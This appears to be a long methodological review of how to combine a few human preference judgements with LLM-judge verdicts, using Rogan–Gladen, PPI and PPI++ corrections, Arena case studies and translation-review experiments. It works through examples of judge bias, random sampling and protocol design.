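If organisers know from the start that people can judge only some of the pairs, they can choose that subset at random. Recent work on selective human review takes this approach, usually with a model judge scoring everything. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which people rate a subsample, so the chance of a human rating is known by design and need not be estimated. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that if the choice of pairs does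 not depend on the human or model verdicts, the uncollected human verdicts are missing completely at random.

This holds only if reviewers judge everything in the subset. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) fixed its selection rule before any automatic scores existed. A hash function, which turns each task's identifier into an arbitrary but repeatable number, picked one task for each of 188 people, so nobody could steer the choice towards favourable cases. The researchers planned for people to compare eight outputs per task, or 1,504 in all, but collected no human ratings. They therefore did not report human agreement or claim that people had confirmed their results.

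## Filling in missing human judgements with a model judge

A language model can judge every pair in a study cheaply, while people may have time for only a tenth of them. If that tenth is a random sample, organisers can use it to measure the model's errors and correct its verdicts on the rest. The corrected win rate is a sound estimate of what people prefer, even when the model judges poorly. With real votes, however, adding the model's verdicts has usually made the estimate only a little more precise.

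### Why a judge's average is biased

A model judge that compares A and B can make two kinds of error. It can pick A where people prefer B, or B where people prefer A. Let $\theta$ be B's true win rate among people. Let $q_1$ be the share of pairs the judge gets right when people prefer B, and $q_0$ the share it gets right when they prefer A. The win rate that the judge gives B is then, on average,

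$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

This equals $\theta$ only if the two kinds of error are equally common. A judge with $q_1 = 0.80$ and $q_0 = 0.57$ is biased towards B. If people prefer B on 40% of pairs, the judge will pick B on 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.60, or 58%, so B appears to win even though people prefer A more often. If people prefer B on 90% of pairs, the judge will pick it on only 76%. The judge's errors pull every win rate towards 68%.

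Collecting more verdicts from the same judge narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on 4,676 Arena matches. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording of its instructions were reasonably reliable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time.

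### Three corrections, worked through

Suppose organisers have 1,000 pairs of responses from models A and B. Reviewers choose the better response in 100 pairs picked at random (the human-labelled sample), and a model judge does the same for all 1,000. Ties are not allowed. The results for the human-labelled sample are as follows.

| | People prefer B | People prefer A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks B | 45 | 19 | 64 |
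| Judge picks A | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

On the other 900 pairs, the judge picks B 62% of the time. From the human verdicts alone, B's estimated win rate is 56%, with a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. We want to know whether adding the judge's 900 verdicts can improve this estimate.

**Rogan–Gladen.** Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation for $p$ to find $\theta$:

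$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's win rate for B on the 900 pairs, 0.62. The sample gives $\hat q_1 = 45/56 = 0.80$ and $\hat q_0 = 25/44 = 0.57$, so the estimate is 0.188 / 0.372, or 51%. Dividing by 0.372 multiplies every chance error by about 2.7, and the standard error is 13 percentage points. The denominator would be zero if the judge were no better than chance.

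**Prediction-powered inference (PPI).** Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. It measures how far the judge's win rate is from the human one on the $m$ pairs that have both verdicts, and subtracts the difference:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p - \left(\bar{\hat y} - \bar y\right)$$

On the human-labelled sample, $\bar{\hat y}$ is the judge's win rate for B and $\bar y$ is the human one. The judge picked B on 64 of the 100 pairs and people on 56, so the estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. With $n$ pairs that only the judge has seen, the variance is

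$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree (0.30) and $b$ is the judge's bias (0.08). The standard error comes to 5.7 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The 900 verdicts contribute little noise, but the estimate of the bias rests on the same 100 pairs, and with 30% disagreement it is noisier than the human win rate itself. In a close contest, plain PPI can't beat the human verdicts alone unless the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of pairs.

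**PPI++.** Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic fixed this problem by adding a weight, $\lambda$, that controls how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar y + \lambda\left(\hat p - \bar{\hat y}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the human-only estimate, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts the human one. People preferred B on 45 of the 64 pairs where the judge picked B (70%), and on 11 of the 36 where it picked A (31%). Multiplying the difference, 0.40, by $n/(n+m)$, which is 0.9, gives $\lambda = 0.36$. The estimate is then 56 + 0.36 × (62 − 64), or 55.3%, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

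A simpler calculation gives the same figure. The judge picked B on 622 of all 1,000 pairs. If people prefer B on 70.3% of those and on 30.6% of the other 378, they prefer it on 553 pairs, or 55.3%. Chen and colleagues proved that when only two verdicts are possible, a well-tuned PPI++ is equivalent to this calculation in large samples, and that no standard estimator gives a more precise estimate from the same data. They also proved that plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect.

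| Method | B's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62% | 1.6 | 59–65% |
| 100 human verdicts alone | 56% | 5.0 | 46–66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 51% | 13.0 | 25–76% |
| PPI | 54% | 5.7 | 43–65% |
| PPI++ | 55% | 4.6 | 46–64% |

Only the judge's uncorrected estimate appears to show which model is better, because its interval ignores the judge's bias. The estimated bias towards B is 8 points with a standard error of 5.4, so the sample is too small even to establish that the judge favours B.

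If the study allows ties, PPI and PPI++ still work when each tie counts as half a win. Rogan–Gladen, however, needs a three-by-three table of error rates, which organisers would have to estimate from even fewer verdicts per cell.

### What a judge's verdicts are worth

The 100 human verdicts and 900 model verdicts together are as precise as about 115 human verdicts, so the 900 are worth 15 more human ones. In general, the equivalent number of human verdicts is

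$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, 0.38 in the example. The next table assumes that each model wins half the time and that the judge's errors are evenly split, which makes $\rho$ twice the agreement rate minus one. That is why 70% agreement gives 17 extra verdicts instead of 15.

| Judge agrees with people on | Human verdicts gained from 900 model verdicts | Gained from unlimited model verdicts |
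|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 70% | 17 | 19 |
| 80% | 48 | 56 |
| 90% | 136 | 178 |
| 95% | 269 | 426 |

Using a better judge helps far more than collecting more model verdicts. On Arena votes, agreement between model judges and humans has been towards the low end of the table. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives 62.9% for Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons. At those rates, 900 model verdicts are worth roughly 6 and 14 human verdicts, respectively.

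Part of the shortfall arises because people disagree with each other. If 75% of them prefer the more popular response in every pair, a judge that always picked that response would match a randomly chosen person only 75% of the time. Its 900 verdicts would be worth 29 human ones. Newer models should come closer to this limit than the judges in these tests, but they can't exceed it, because nobody can predict which individual will dissent.

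The agreement rate can also make a judge look better than it is when one model usually wins. Xu and Sun wanted to estimate the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model that won 76% of its 5,360 decisive comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72.05% of these, which is higher than its overall rate but lower than the 76% it would have reached by always picking GPT-4-1106-Preview. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and people's was only 0.18, so even unlimited verdicts from it would improve the estimate about as much as adding three human verdicts to every 100.

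### Tests on Arena votes

Arena's archive suits these methods because researchers can hide most of the votes, estimate a win rate from the rest using a model judge, and compare the result with the full vote. Chen and colleagues did this in January 2026 for three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, each with 414 to 494 votes. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, kept a random 10% of the votes as the human-labelled sample, calculated 90% intervals, and repeated the process with 1,000 random splits.

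The uncorrected judge was unreliable. In three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, its interval never contained the true win rate. In another, the interval almost always contained it, because the two kinds of error happened to cancel. The intervals from PPI++ and two equivalent methods contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as they should, and averaged 27 to 30 points wide. The averages were 35 to 44 points for plain PPI and 76 to 96 points, nearly the whole scale, for Rogan–Gladen.

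Chen and colleagues compared the corrections only with one another and did not report results for the human votes alone. For samples of 41 to 49 human votes, the usual formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The model judges therefore seem to have added nothing in this test, although PPI++ kept them from making the estimates worse.

Xu and Sun included an estimate from human votes alone among the methods they compared. They drew 100 to 500 human votes at random, added GPT-5.2's verdicts on another 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. PPI++ had only marginally lower error than the human-only estimate. They then trained a classifier to predict from the text of a comparison whether GPT-5.2's verdict would match the human one, and used GPT-5.2's verdicts only where a match was likely. This does not bias the result, because the filter applies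 equally to comparisons with and without human votes. The filtered version had clearly lower error than the other methods in every setting. However, training the classifier also takes human verdicts, which organisers of a new study would have to collect first.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction and derive a confidence interval for it that allows for errors in both the judge's average and its estimated accuracy. They tested it on the Arena win rates of six early models, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the human-labelled sample. Over 100 random splits, the correction removed nearly all the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time.

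They also asked whether organisers with a fixed number of human verdicts should use them to correct a model judge or simply count them. When two models are evenly matched, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than counting only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time whichever model people prefer, even with unlimited model verdicts. None of seven judges met this condition on Arena comparisons involving the early model Alpaca-13B; Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, where it agreed with people more often. PPI++ has no equivalent threshold in large samples, because it gives a weak judge a weight near zero.

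A correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues checked how often each method put the six models in exactly the right order.

| Judge | Share of votes used for correction | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, and correcting them with a small human sample mostly added noise. The correction helped when the human sample was larger. Organisers need human verdicts to tell whether the correction will help, and a small sample may not be enough.

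### Why the human sample must be random

All of these estimates assume that the judge's errors on the human-labelled pairs are representative of its errors on the others. Choosing the pairs for human labelling at random ensures this, apart from chance variation. Some pairs can be more likely to be selected than others, provided the organisers know the selection probabilities and weight the verdicts accordingly.

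Organisers often break this condition to save reviewers' time, by sending people only the pairs that look difficult, such as those on which the judge was unsure or two judges disagreed. Suppose the 1,000 pairs divide as follows. The last column shows what people would say if they judged every pair.

| | Pairs | Judge picks B | People would prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 800 | 520 (65%) | 500 (62.5%) |
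| Flagged as difficult | 200 | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 560 (56%) |

If reviewers judge 100 of the flagged pairs, they will prefer B on about 30, and the judge will appear to overstate B's win rate by 20 points. PPI subtracts those 20 points from 62% and gives 42%. PPI++ gives an estimate between 30% and 42%. All of these estimates imply that people prefer A, although B would win 56% of the pairs.

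Reviewing all 200 flagged pairs and trusting the judge on the rest does better, giving 520 + 60 = 580, or 58%. But the remaining two-point error comes entirely from pairs that nobody checked, so the organisers cannot detect it, and they could not detect a ten-point error in those pairs either.

The organisers can fix this by reviewing some unflagged pairs as well. They could pick 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs at random and correct each group separately. On average, they would find a bias of 20 points in the flagged group and 2.5 in the unflagged group. Weighted by group size, the overall bias is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 6 points, and correcting for it gives the right answer of 56%.

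Rogan–Gladen can correct for a human-labelled sample that is unrepresentative only in its human win rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ in a contest that people would split evenly, and varied the human win rate in the sample from 25% to 75%. Suppose B wins 75% of the human-labelled pairs, perhaps because they come from an older study. The judge also picks B on 75% of them, so PPI's estimate of the judge's bias is zero. On the new pairs the judge picks B 60% of the time, and PPI leaves that figure uncorrected. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%, which is correct. It requires only that the judge's two accuracy rates be the same in both sets of pairs. That may hold for an older random sample of similar prompts. It won't hold for flagged pairs, because organisers flag the pairs on which they expect the judge to be less accurate.

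### Choosing pairs for review as verdicts arrive

Organisers can still direct reviewers towards difficult pairs if they make the choice by lottery. For each pair, software sets a probability of human review, $\pi_i$, using the judge's verdict and any earlier human verdicts, and then draws at random. The estimate over all $N$ pairs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

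Here $y_i$ is the human verdict (1 for B, 0 for A), $f_i$ is the predicted verdict, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the pair and 0 otherwise. As in inverse probability weighting, the gap between verdict and prediction counts four times if a reviewed pair had a one-in-four chance of review. Every pair needs some chance of review, even if the judge is very confident.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that the best probabilities for choosing pairs for human review are proportional to how unpredictable the human verdict is, within set limits. This differs from reviewing pairs on which the model judges disagree, since several judges can agree on a pair that divides people. Their method learns the probabilities as verdicts come in and produces a confidence sequence, so organisers can stop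 as soon as the result is precise enough.

On Arena data, the method needed about 870 human verdicts on average to narrow the interval to ten points, 21% fewer than the best rival, which needed about 1,100. If the organisers fix the number of verdicts in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of that width takes about 385 human verdicts and no model judge. The adaptive method therefore seems worthwhile mainly for evaluations that run continuously or whose end can't be predicted.

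Public voting sites raise a related problem because they choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapted PPI++ to this setting by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that match-up. They simulated 10,000 votes on ten models' responses under four rules for choosing match-ups, and calculated 90% intervals for the differences between models' scores. They recorded how often the interval contained the true difference for the pair of models where it did so least often.

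| Rule for choosing match-ups | PPI++ without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the current top models | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly models with close scores | 0% | 88% |
| Modelled on Arena's 2024 rule | 86% | 87% |
| Modelled on Arena's 2025 rule | 17% | 88% |

The 2024 rule did little damage because it chose match-ups almost evenly. When the site favoured the top models, the weighted method also gave intervals 19% narrower than those from human votes alone with the same weights. That gain may not be as large in real voting, because the researchers simulated human preferences with another AI model's scores, which judges may predict more easily than they predict people's preferences.

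### Whether a judge can replace reviewers

The methods so far all keep human reviewers in the study. A more ambitious proposal is to check a model judge against human reviewers once and then use only the model.

In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for deciding when using a model in place of human reviewers is justified. Organisers need at least three reviewers and a modest sample of items that they have all judged. They set one reviewer aside, compare how well that person and the model each match the remaining reviewers, and repeat this for everyone on the panel. The model passes if, with a small allowance for being cheaper, it does as well as at least half of the reviewers. The reasoning is that organisers already accept a single reviewer's verdict on many pairs, so they have no grounds for rejecting a model that matches the panel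 as well as a typical member does.

This is a sensible standard for individual verdicts and allows for disagreement between people, but it gives weaker support for a win rate. When 50 people share the work, one reviewer's fondness for long answers affects a fiftieth of the verdicts, and another reviewer may prefer short ones. If a model judge replaces all 50, its biases affect every pair. It could match the panel as well as any individual does and still shift the win rate by 8 points, as the judge in the worked example may have done.

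Supporters can reply that many organisers want only a ranking, which a biased judge can still get right. The judge with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.57 turns true win rates of 40% and 60% into 58% and 65%, which are wrong but in the correct order. The ranking from Arena's AutoEval correlates with live votes at above 0.98, which is good evidence that this can work on a large scale when a judge is trained on millions of votes.

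This defence holds only if the judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the response, and self-preference breaks that condition. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Such a judge moves its developer's models up the ranking, and collecting more verdicts will not reveal the bias. Choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison is an obvious precaution, but the judge may still favour models that write as it does.

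Organisers can remove some of a model judge's biases without human help. Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate this bias from a real preference by asking twice, with the order reversed. Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and 50% when A comes second. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 2 to 1, or 67%, with the effect of position removed. No similar method works for self-preference, because organisers can't change which model wrote a response.

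Using several judges averages out only the errors they don't share, and Gao and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that different language models often make highly correlated errors. If nine judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right.

New models are the hardest case, because organisers have no human votes on them and that is when they most want a quick answer. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) estimates the biases of ten judges from 23,284 human comparisons of existing models, then ranks a new model using only the judges' verdicts. This assumes that the judges will treat the new model much as they treated the old ones. The assumption may fail if the model's style is unfamiliar or its developers trained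 it to score well with model judges, and only human verdicts on the new model would reveal the failure.

Sargent and colleagues proved that, even with a very good judge, every match-up must keep some minimum probability of being shown to people, because individual preferences are partly unpredictable. If that probability falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of the match-up's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate as the study grows. A better judge reduces the human review needed for a given precision, but organisers must keep collecting a small random sample of human verdicts for as long as they want to make claims about what people prefer.

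## Controlled experiments on how the comparison is set up

The most useful evidence on how to collect human judgements comes from experiments that change one feature of the protocol, such as the number of responses on the screen, and keep the texts and reviewers the same. Much of this evidence concerns machine translation, partly because WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, ranks competing systems by human judgement. The results may not fully carry over to open-ended writing, such as a chatbot's advice, because reviewers can't check it against a source text as they can a translation.

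### One translation at a time or two side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley et al., 2025) compared three protocols on news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. In the standard protocol, a reviewer sees one translation, highlights each error, and records its type and whether it is major or minor. The errors add up to a score. In the side-by-side protocol, the reviewer marks errors in the same way but sees two translations of the same text together. In the ranking protocol, the reviewer sees both translations but only rates which is better, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

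The reviewers were 18 professional translators. Each document had the same three reviewers under every protocol. The researchers chose ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five per language, and converted all the scores into verdicts (first better, second better or tie) to compare agreement.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
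| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |
| Match-ups with a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Agreement was higher in every case when reviewers saw outputs side by side, but the gain was mostly very small, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it was not significant for these experts. They suggest that less experienced reviewers might benefit more, but they did not test this.

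Ranking seems the best choice for organisers who only want to know which system is better. It showed a significant difference in more match-ups than either form of error marking and took less than half as long. Song and colleagues warn that ranking can miss subtle differences, because in one English–German match-up it reversed the order that both error-marking protocols gave. However, the reversed difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Error marking is still useful for developers who need to know what went wrong.

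Side-by-side display had a much larger effect on how consistently each reviewer marked errors. When two translations of a Chinese text contained the same error, reviewers marked it identically 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. This consistency also matters for the ranking, because a shared error that a reviewer marks in only one system's output counts unfairly against that system.

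Some of this improvement may have a cause other than the side-by-side display, because consistency also rose between systems that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. The researchers think comparing translations sharpened the reviewers' standards in general. But the reviewers had marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so an extra year of practice could also explain the rise. If practice improved all comparisons equally, the display would account for about half of the gain.

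### More than two translations on a screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of timing by having the same reviewers work under every condition, in random order. Its protocol builds on error span annotation (ESA), in which a reviewer marks errors as minor or major, without naming their type, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. Professional translators judged English–Japanese translations of 38 documents by nine systems and one human translator. They saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. Some translations appeared twice so the researchers could check whether reviewers gave them the same score both times.

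| Translations on the screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment (roughly a paragraph) | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap between one reviewer's two scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Stability of the ranking when based on part of the data (1 = identical) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and brought reviewers' scores closest together. Nearly all of the time saving came from adding the second translation, since reviewers then read the source text once for two judgements. Showing three translations roughly halved the reviewing time for news but did not reduce it for social media posts.

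The case for showing exactly three translations at once is weaker. Agreement between reviewers improved at three and fell back at four, for no obvious reason. Reviewers were also slightly less consistent with themselves at three than at one. When asked for the most translations they could handle at once, two reviewers said 2, three said 3 and one said 4.

Reviewers repeated their own scores least consistently in the layout with two translations, which is closest to an ordinary blind comparison. They may still have preferred the same translations both times. A reviewer who scores two translations 80 and 70 the first time and 65 and 55 the second has lowered both scores by 15 points but still prefers the same one.

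WMT (2026) announced contrastive review as one of the largest changes to that year's contest. *In the Blind* (2026), by a team that had entered its own machine-made reference translations, used the published scores to test how the rankings change when organisers weight documents equally instead of segments, a choice they make after the review is over. It recalculated the results from 102,060 items judged by 383 reviewers. The team's entry came 13th of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, but 20th when every document did. Human-edited machine translations rose from eighth to second.

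The segment and document averages differ because reviewers saw each spoken document as one segment but a software document as up to 37. Speech, the entry's weakest area, made up 20% of its judged segments and 66% of its documents. Either average is defensible, but organisers who choose between them after seeing the results can move a system several places in the ranking, even though the scores stay the same.

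### Guidelines, software and the choice of reviewers

Zouhar and colleagues also tested new instructions and a new interface, with one translation on the screen throughout. The old guidelines described four points on the scale. The new ones described five bands, from "not acceptable" to "very good", and came with an interactive tutorial and a colour-coded scale in steps of five. With the new version, two reviewers' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 with the old. Reviewers marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 11% longer. The paper also describes the rankings as more stable, but its figures are almost identical (0.962 with the new version and 0.964 with the old). Because the guidelines, tutorial and scale changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

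Changing only the software made less difference. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual reviewers evaluated 540 translations with ESA, switching between two programs after every three documents. Each reviewer started with a randomly chosen program, so tiredness and practice affected both about equally. Reviewers much preferred the newer program, rating its clarity 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for the older one. They averaged 124 seconds per item with the newer program and 145 with the older one, but the confidence intervals overlap. The three systems ranked in the same order under both programs, with similar gaps between them.

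The choice of reviewers may matter more than any of these changes. Two parts of the *Contrastive ESA* study used the new one-translation protocol, with different reviewers and a different selection of systems. One group spent 167 seconds and marked 3.5 errors per segment, and its reviewers' scores differed by 13.4 points. The other spent 78 seconds and marked 1.9 errors, and its scores differed by 20.0 points. The 6.6-point gap between the groups is more than twice the improvement from either the new guidelines or the three-translation screen. However, the study was not designed to compare the groups, and the selection of systems probably explains part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the slower group agreed more because it took more time or because it was more skilled.

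*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests a protocol called RATE and gives further evidence of how much reviewers can miss. Reviewers using RATE marked 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had marked using ESA, while those assessors had marked only 21% of the errors in the RATE set. If the number of shared errors is about the same counted from either set, the RATE reviewers marked roughly four times as many errors. A separate set of ESA annotations covered 52% of the RATE errors, so ESA alone cannot account for all the errors that WMT's assessors missed.

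### Order, neighbouring responses and length

Random order protects a comparison from position bias, but organisers may still want to know how large the bias is. Zouhar and colleagues found very little difference in scores between positions on the screen. Their reviewers were professionals who scored each translation on a fixed scale and could go back to change earlier answers. The finding might not hold for hurried visitors choosing between two long chatbot responses.

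Model judges can be far more sensitive to order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed. Depending on the model, judges chose the same position both times, and so reversed their preference, on 24% to 53% of pairs. A judge that picked at random would do so on 50%.

Organisers can run the same test on people by showing some pairs again in reverse order. A reviewer who chooses the same side both times has reversed their preference. A high number of these reversals could come from position bias or carelessness, but careless reviewers should choose the left response twice about as often as the right. If 40 of 50 reversals are left both times, reviewers are favouring the left.

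The quality of the other responses on the screen can also affect a score. In the *Contrastive ESA* study, a translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. By one measure, the effect was 1.4 points with three translations on the screen, more than the 0.6-point gap between the top two systems in that condition. Random grouping spreads this penalty fairly evenly, but a schedule that mostly shows the leading systems together would lower their scores slightly, because their translations would appear beside strong ones more often. WMT planned to combine contrastive review with dynamic sampling, which adjusts how often each system appears, so it seems worth checking whether this happens there.

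Longer texts may be harder to compare. Song and colleagues divided their segments into three groups by length and found the highest agreement on the shortest, in both side-by-side protocols. They suggest that reviewers struggle to keep two long passages in mind. But they did not vary the length of the same text, and long passages also contain more to disagree about. To isolate the effect of length on preferences, organisers would have to show some reviewers a short response and others a padded version of it, both paired with the same competing response. The same design works for formatting if one version adds bullet points and headings without changing the wording.

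### What a tie option changes

Song and colleagues found that the number of ties depended on the protocol. When reviewers scored each translation separately, a tie occurred only if a reviewer happened to give both the same score, which was about 7% of the time. When the same reviewers could choose "about the same", they did so in 16–19% of comparisons. A low tie rate therefore does not show that reviewers can detect fine differences. Some of the apparent differences arose because reviewers marked an error in one translation and overlooked it in the other.

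Ties can also account for most of the disagreement between reviewers. In 63% of the disagreements in the study by Casu and colleagues, one reviewer called a tie and the other preferred one answer. The published figures suggest that two of their reviewers would agree on 56% of pairs overall and that each would call a tie on 23%. If so, their verdicts combined roughly as follows.

| Verdicts of two reviewers on the same pair | Share |
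|---|---|
| Both prefer the same answer | 47% |
| They prefer opposite answers | 16% |
| One ties and the other has a preference | 28% |
| Both tie | 9% |

Outright contradiction is thus fairly rare. When both reviewers chose a side, they chose the same one about three quarters of the time. Casu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.68 for these cases and conclude that reviewers agree well when they pick a side. Coding verdicts by model name again seems to have inflated the kappa, since agreeing three quarters of the time on a choice between two answers gives a kappa of about 0.5.

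Removing the tie option could make verdicts look more consistent without adding any information. If everyone who tied guessed instead, half of the guesses would match the other reviewer's verdict, so raw agreement would rise from 56% to about 65%. Agreement corrected for chance would stay at about 0.3, because chance agreement would rise too.

If reviewers who tied had slight preferences, and these matched the other reviewer's choice three times out of four, forcing them to choose would instead raise raw agreement to about 73% and kappa to about 0.45. Casu and colleagues had no group without a tie option, so their data cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

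Organisers can check whether ties are real by keeping the tie option and asking reviewers who select it, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" If the answers split evenly between the models and different reviewers' answers rarely match, the ties are real and forcing a choice would only add noise. If the answers clearly favour one model, the tie option alone was missing part of the preference for it. Because the original verdicts are kept, organisers can calculate the win rate with or without the forced choices.

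### Seeing a model's verdict first

Organisers sometimes ask people to check a model judge's verdict instead of giving their own. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), three people saw a model's ranking of texts written at five levels of a quality such as humour, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed on 14 of 18 rankings (78%), counting "somewhat agree" as half. But everyone saw the model's ranking first, which may have led them to accept some orders they would not have chosen themselves, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To measure it, organisers could randomly assign half of the reviewers to rank the texts before seeing the model's ranking, and compare how often the two groups match it.

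Translation reviewers can face the same risk. Zouhar and Kocmi's software has a mode in which a model marks likely errors and people edit its marks. This may save time, but reviewers may look less carefully at passages the model left unmarked.

Anchoring is especially harmful when organisers use the human verdicts to correct a model judge. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with both kinds of verdict, the judge picked model B in 19 pairs where people preferred A, and A in 11 where people preferred B, so it overstated B's win rate by 8 points. If reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts first and adopted them in a quarter of those 30 cases, agreement with the judge would have risen from 70% to 77.5%, and its measured bias would have fallen from 8 points to 6. Prediction-powered inference would then have put B's win rate at 56% instead of 54%. The judge would have looked more accurate because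 it had influenced the people checking it. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdicts before they see the model's.

### Higher agreement and truer verdicts

An experiment with random assignment can show that a change in layout or instructions raised agreement, but higher agreement alone does not show that the verdicts became more accurate.

A reliable scoring method can still rank translations wrongly, as happened at WMT. From 2016, its reviewers scored translations from 0 to 100 without marking errors. According to Song and colleagues, the method was reliable when each item had at least 15 judgements, but as machine translation improved, it wrongly placed high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021, WMT introduced error marking by experts who could see the surrounding text.

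The human translator's rank also changed in the *Contrastive ESA* study. The human came fifth of ten when reviewers saw one translation at a time, 4.9 points behind the leader, and third when they saw three, 1.9 points behind. The higher rank would suggest that reviewers had become more accurate only if the human translation really was among the best. WMT's history may suggest that it was, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to confirm it.

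Song and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. In Chinese–English, reviewers marked 3,027 major errors of meaning when they saw translations side by side and 2,120 when they saw them one at a time. Some of the increase came from relabelling errors of style or terminology. The researchers then read 50 random segments from one system and found many errors of meaning that reviewers had missed when they saw the translations one at a time. This finding is better evidence for side-by-side review than the small rise in alpha, although it depends on the researchers' own reading.

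Organisers can test a protocol more directly by planting errors. For example, they can take 100 sound responses, change a date or delete a necessary step in each, and show reviewers the original beside the altered copy. If reviewers choose the original 90 times under one protocol and 75 times under another, the first is better at revealing that kind of error, even if its kappa is lower. This test doesn't work for questions of taste, such as whether a brief answer is better than a detailed one. For those, organisers can check how well each protocol's verdicts predict which model a new group of users prefers after working with both.

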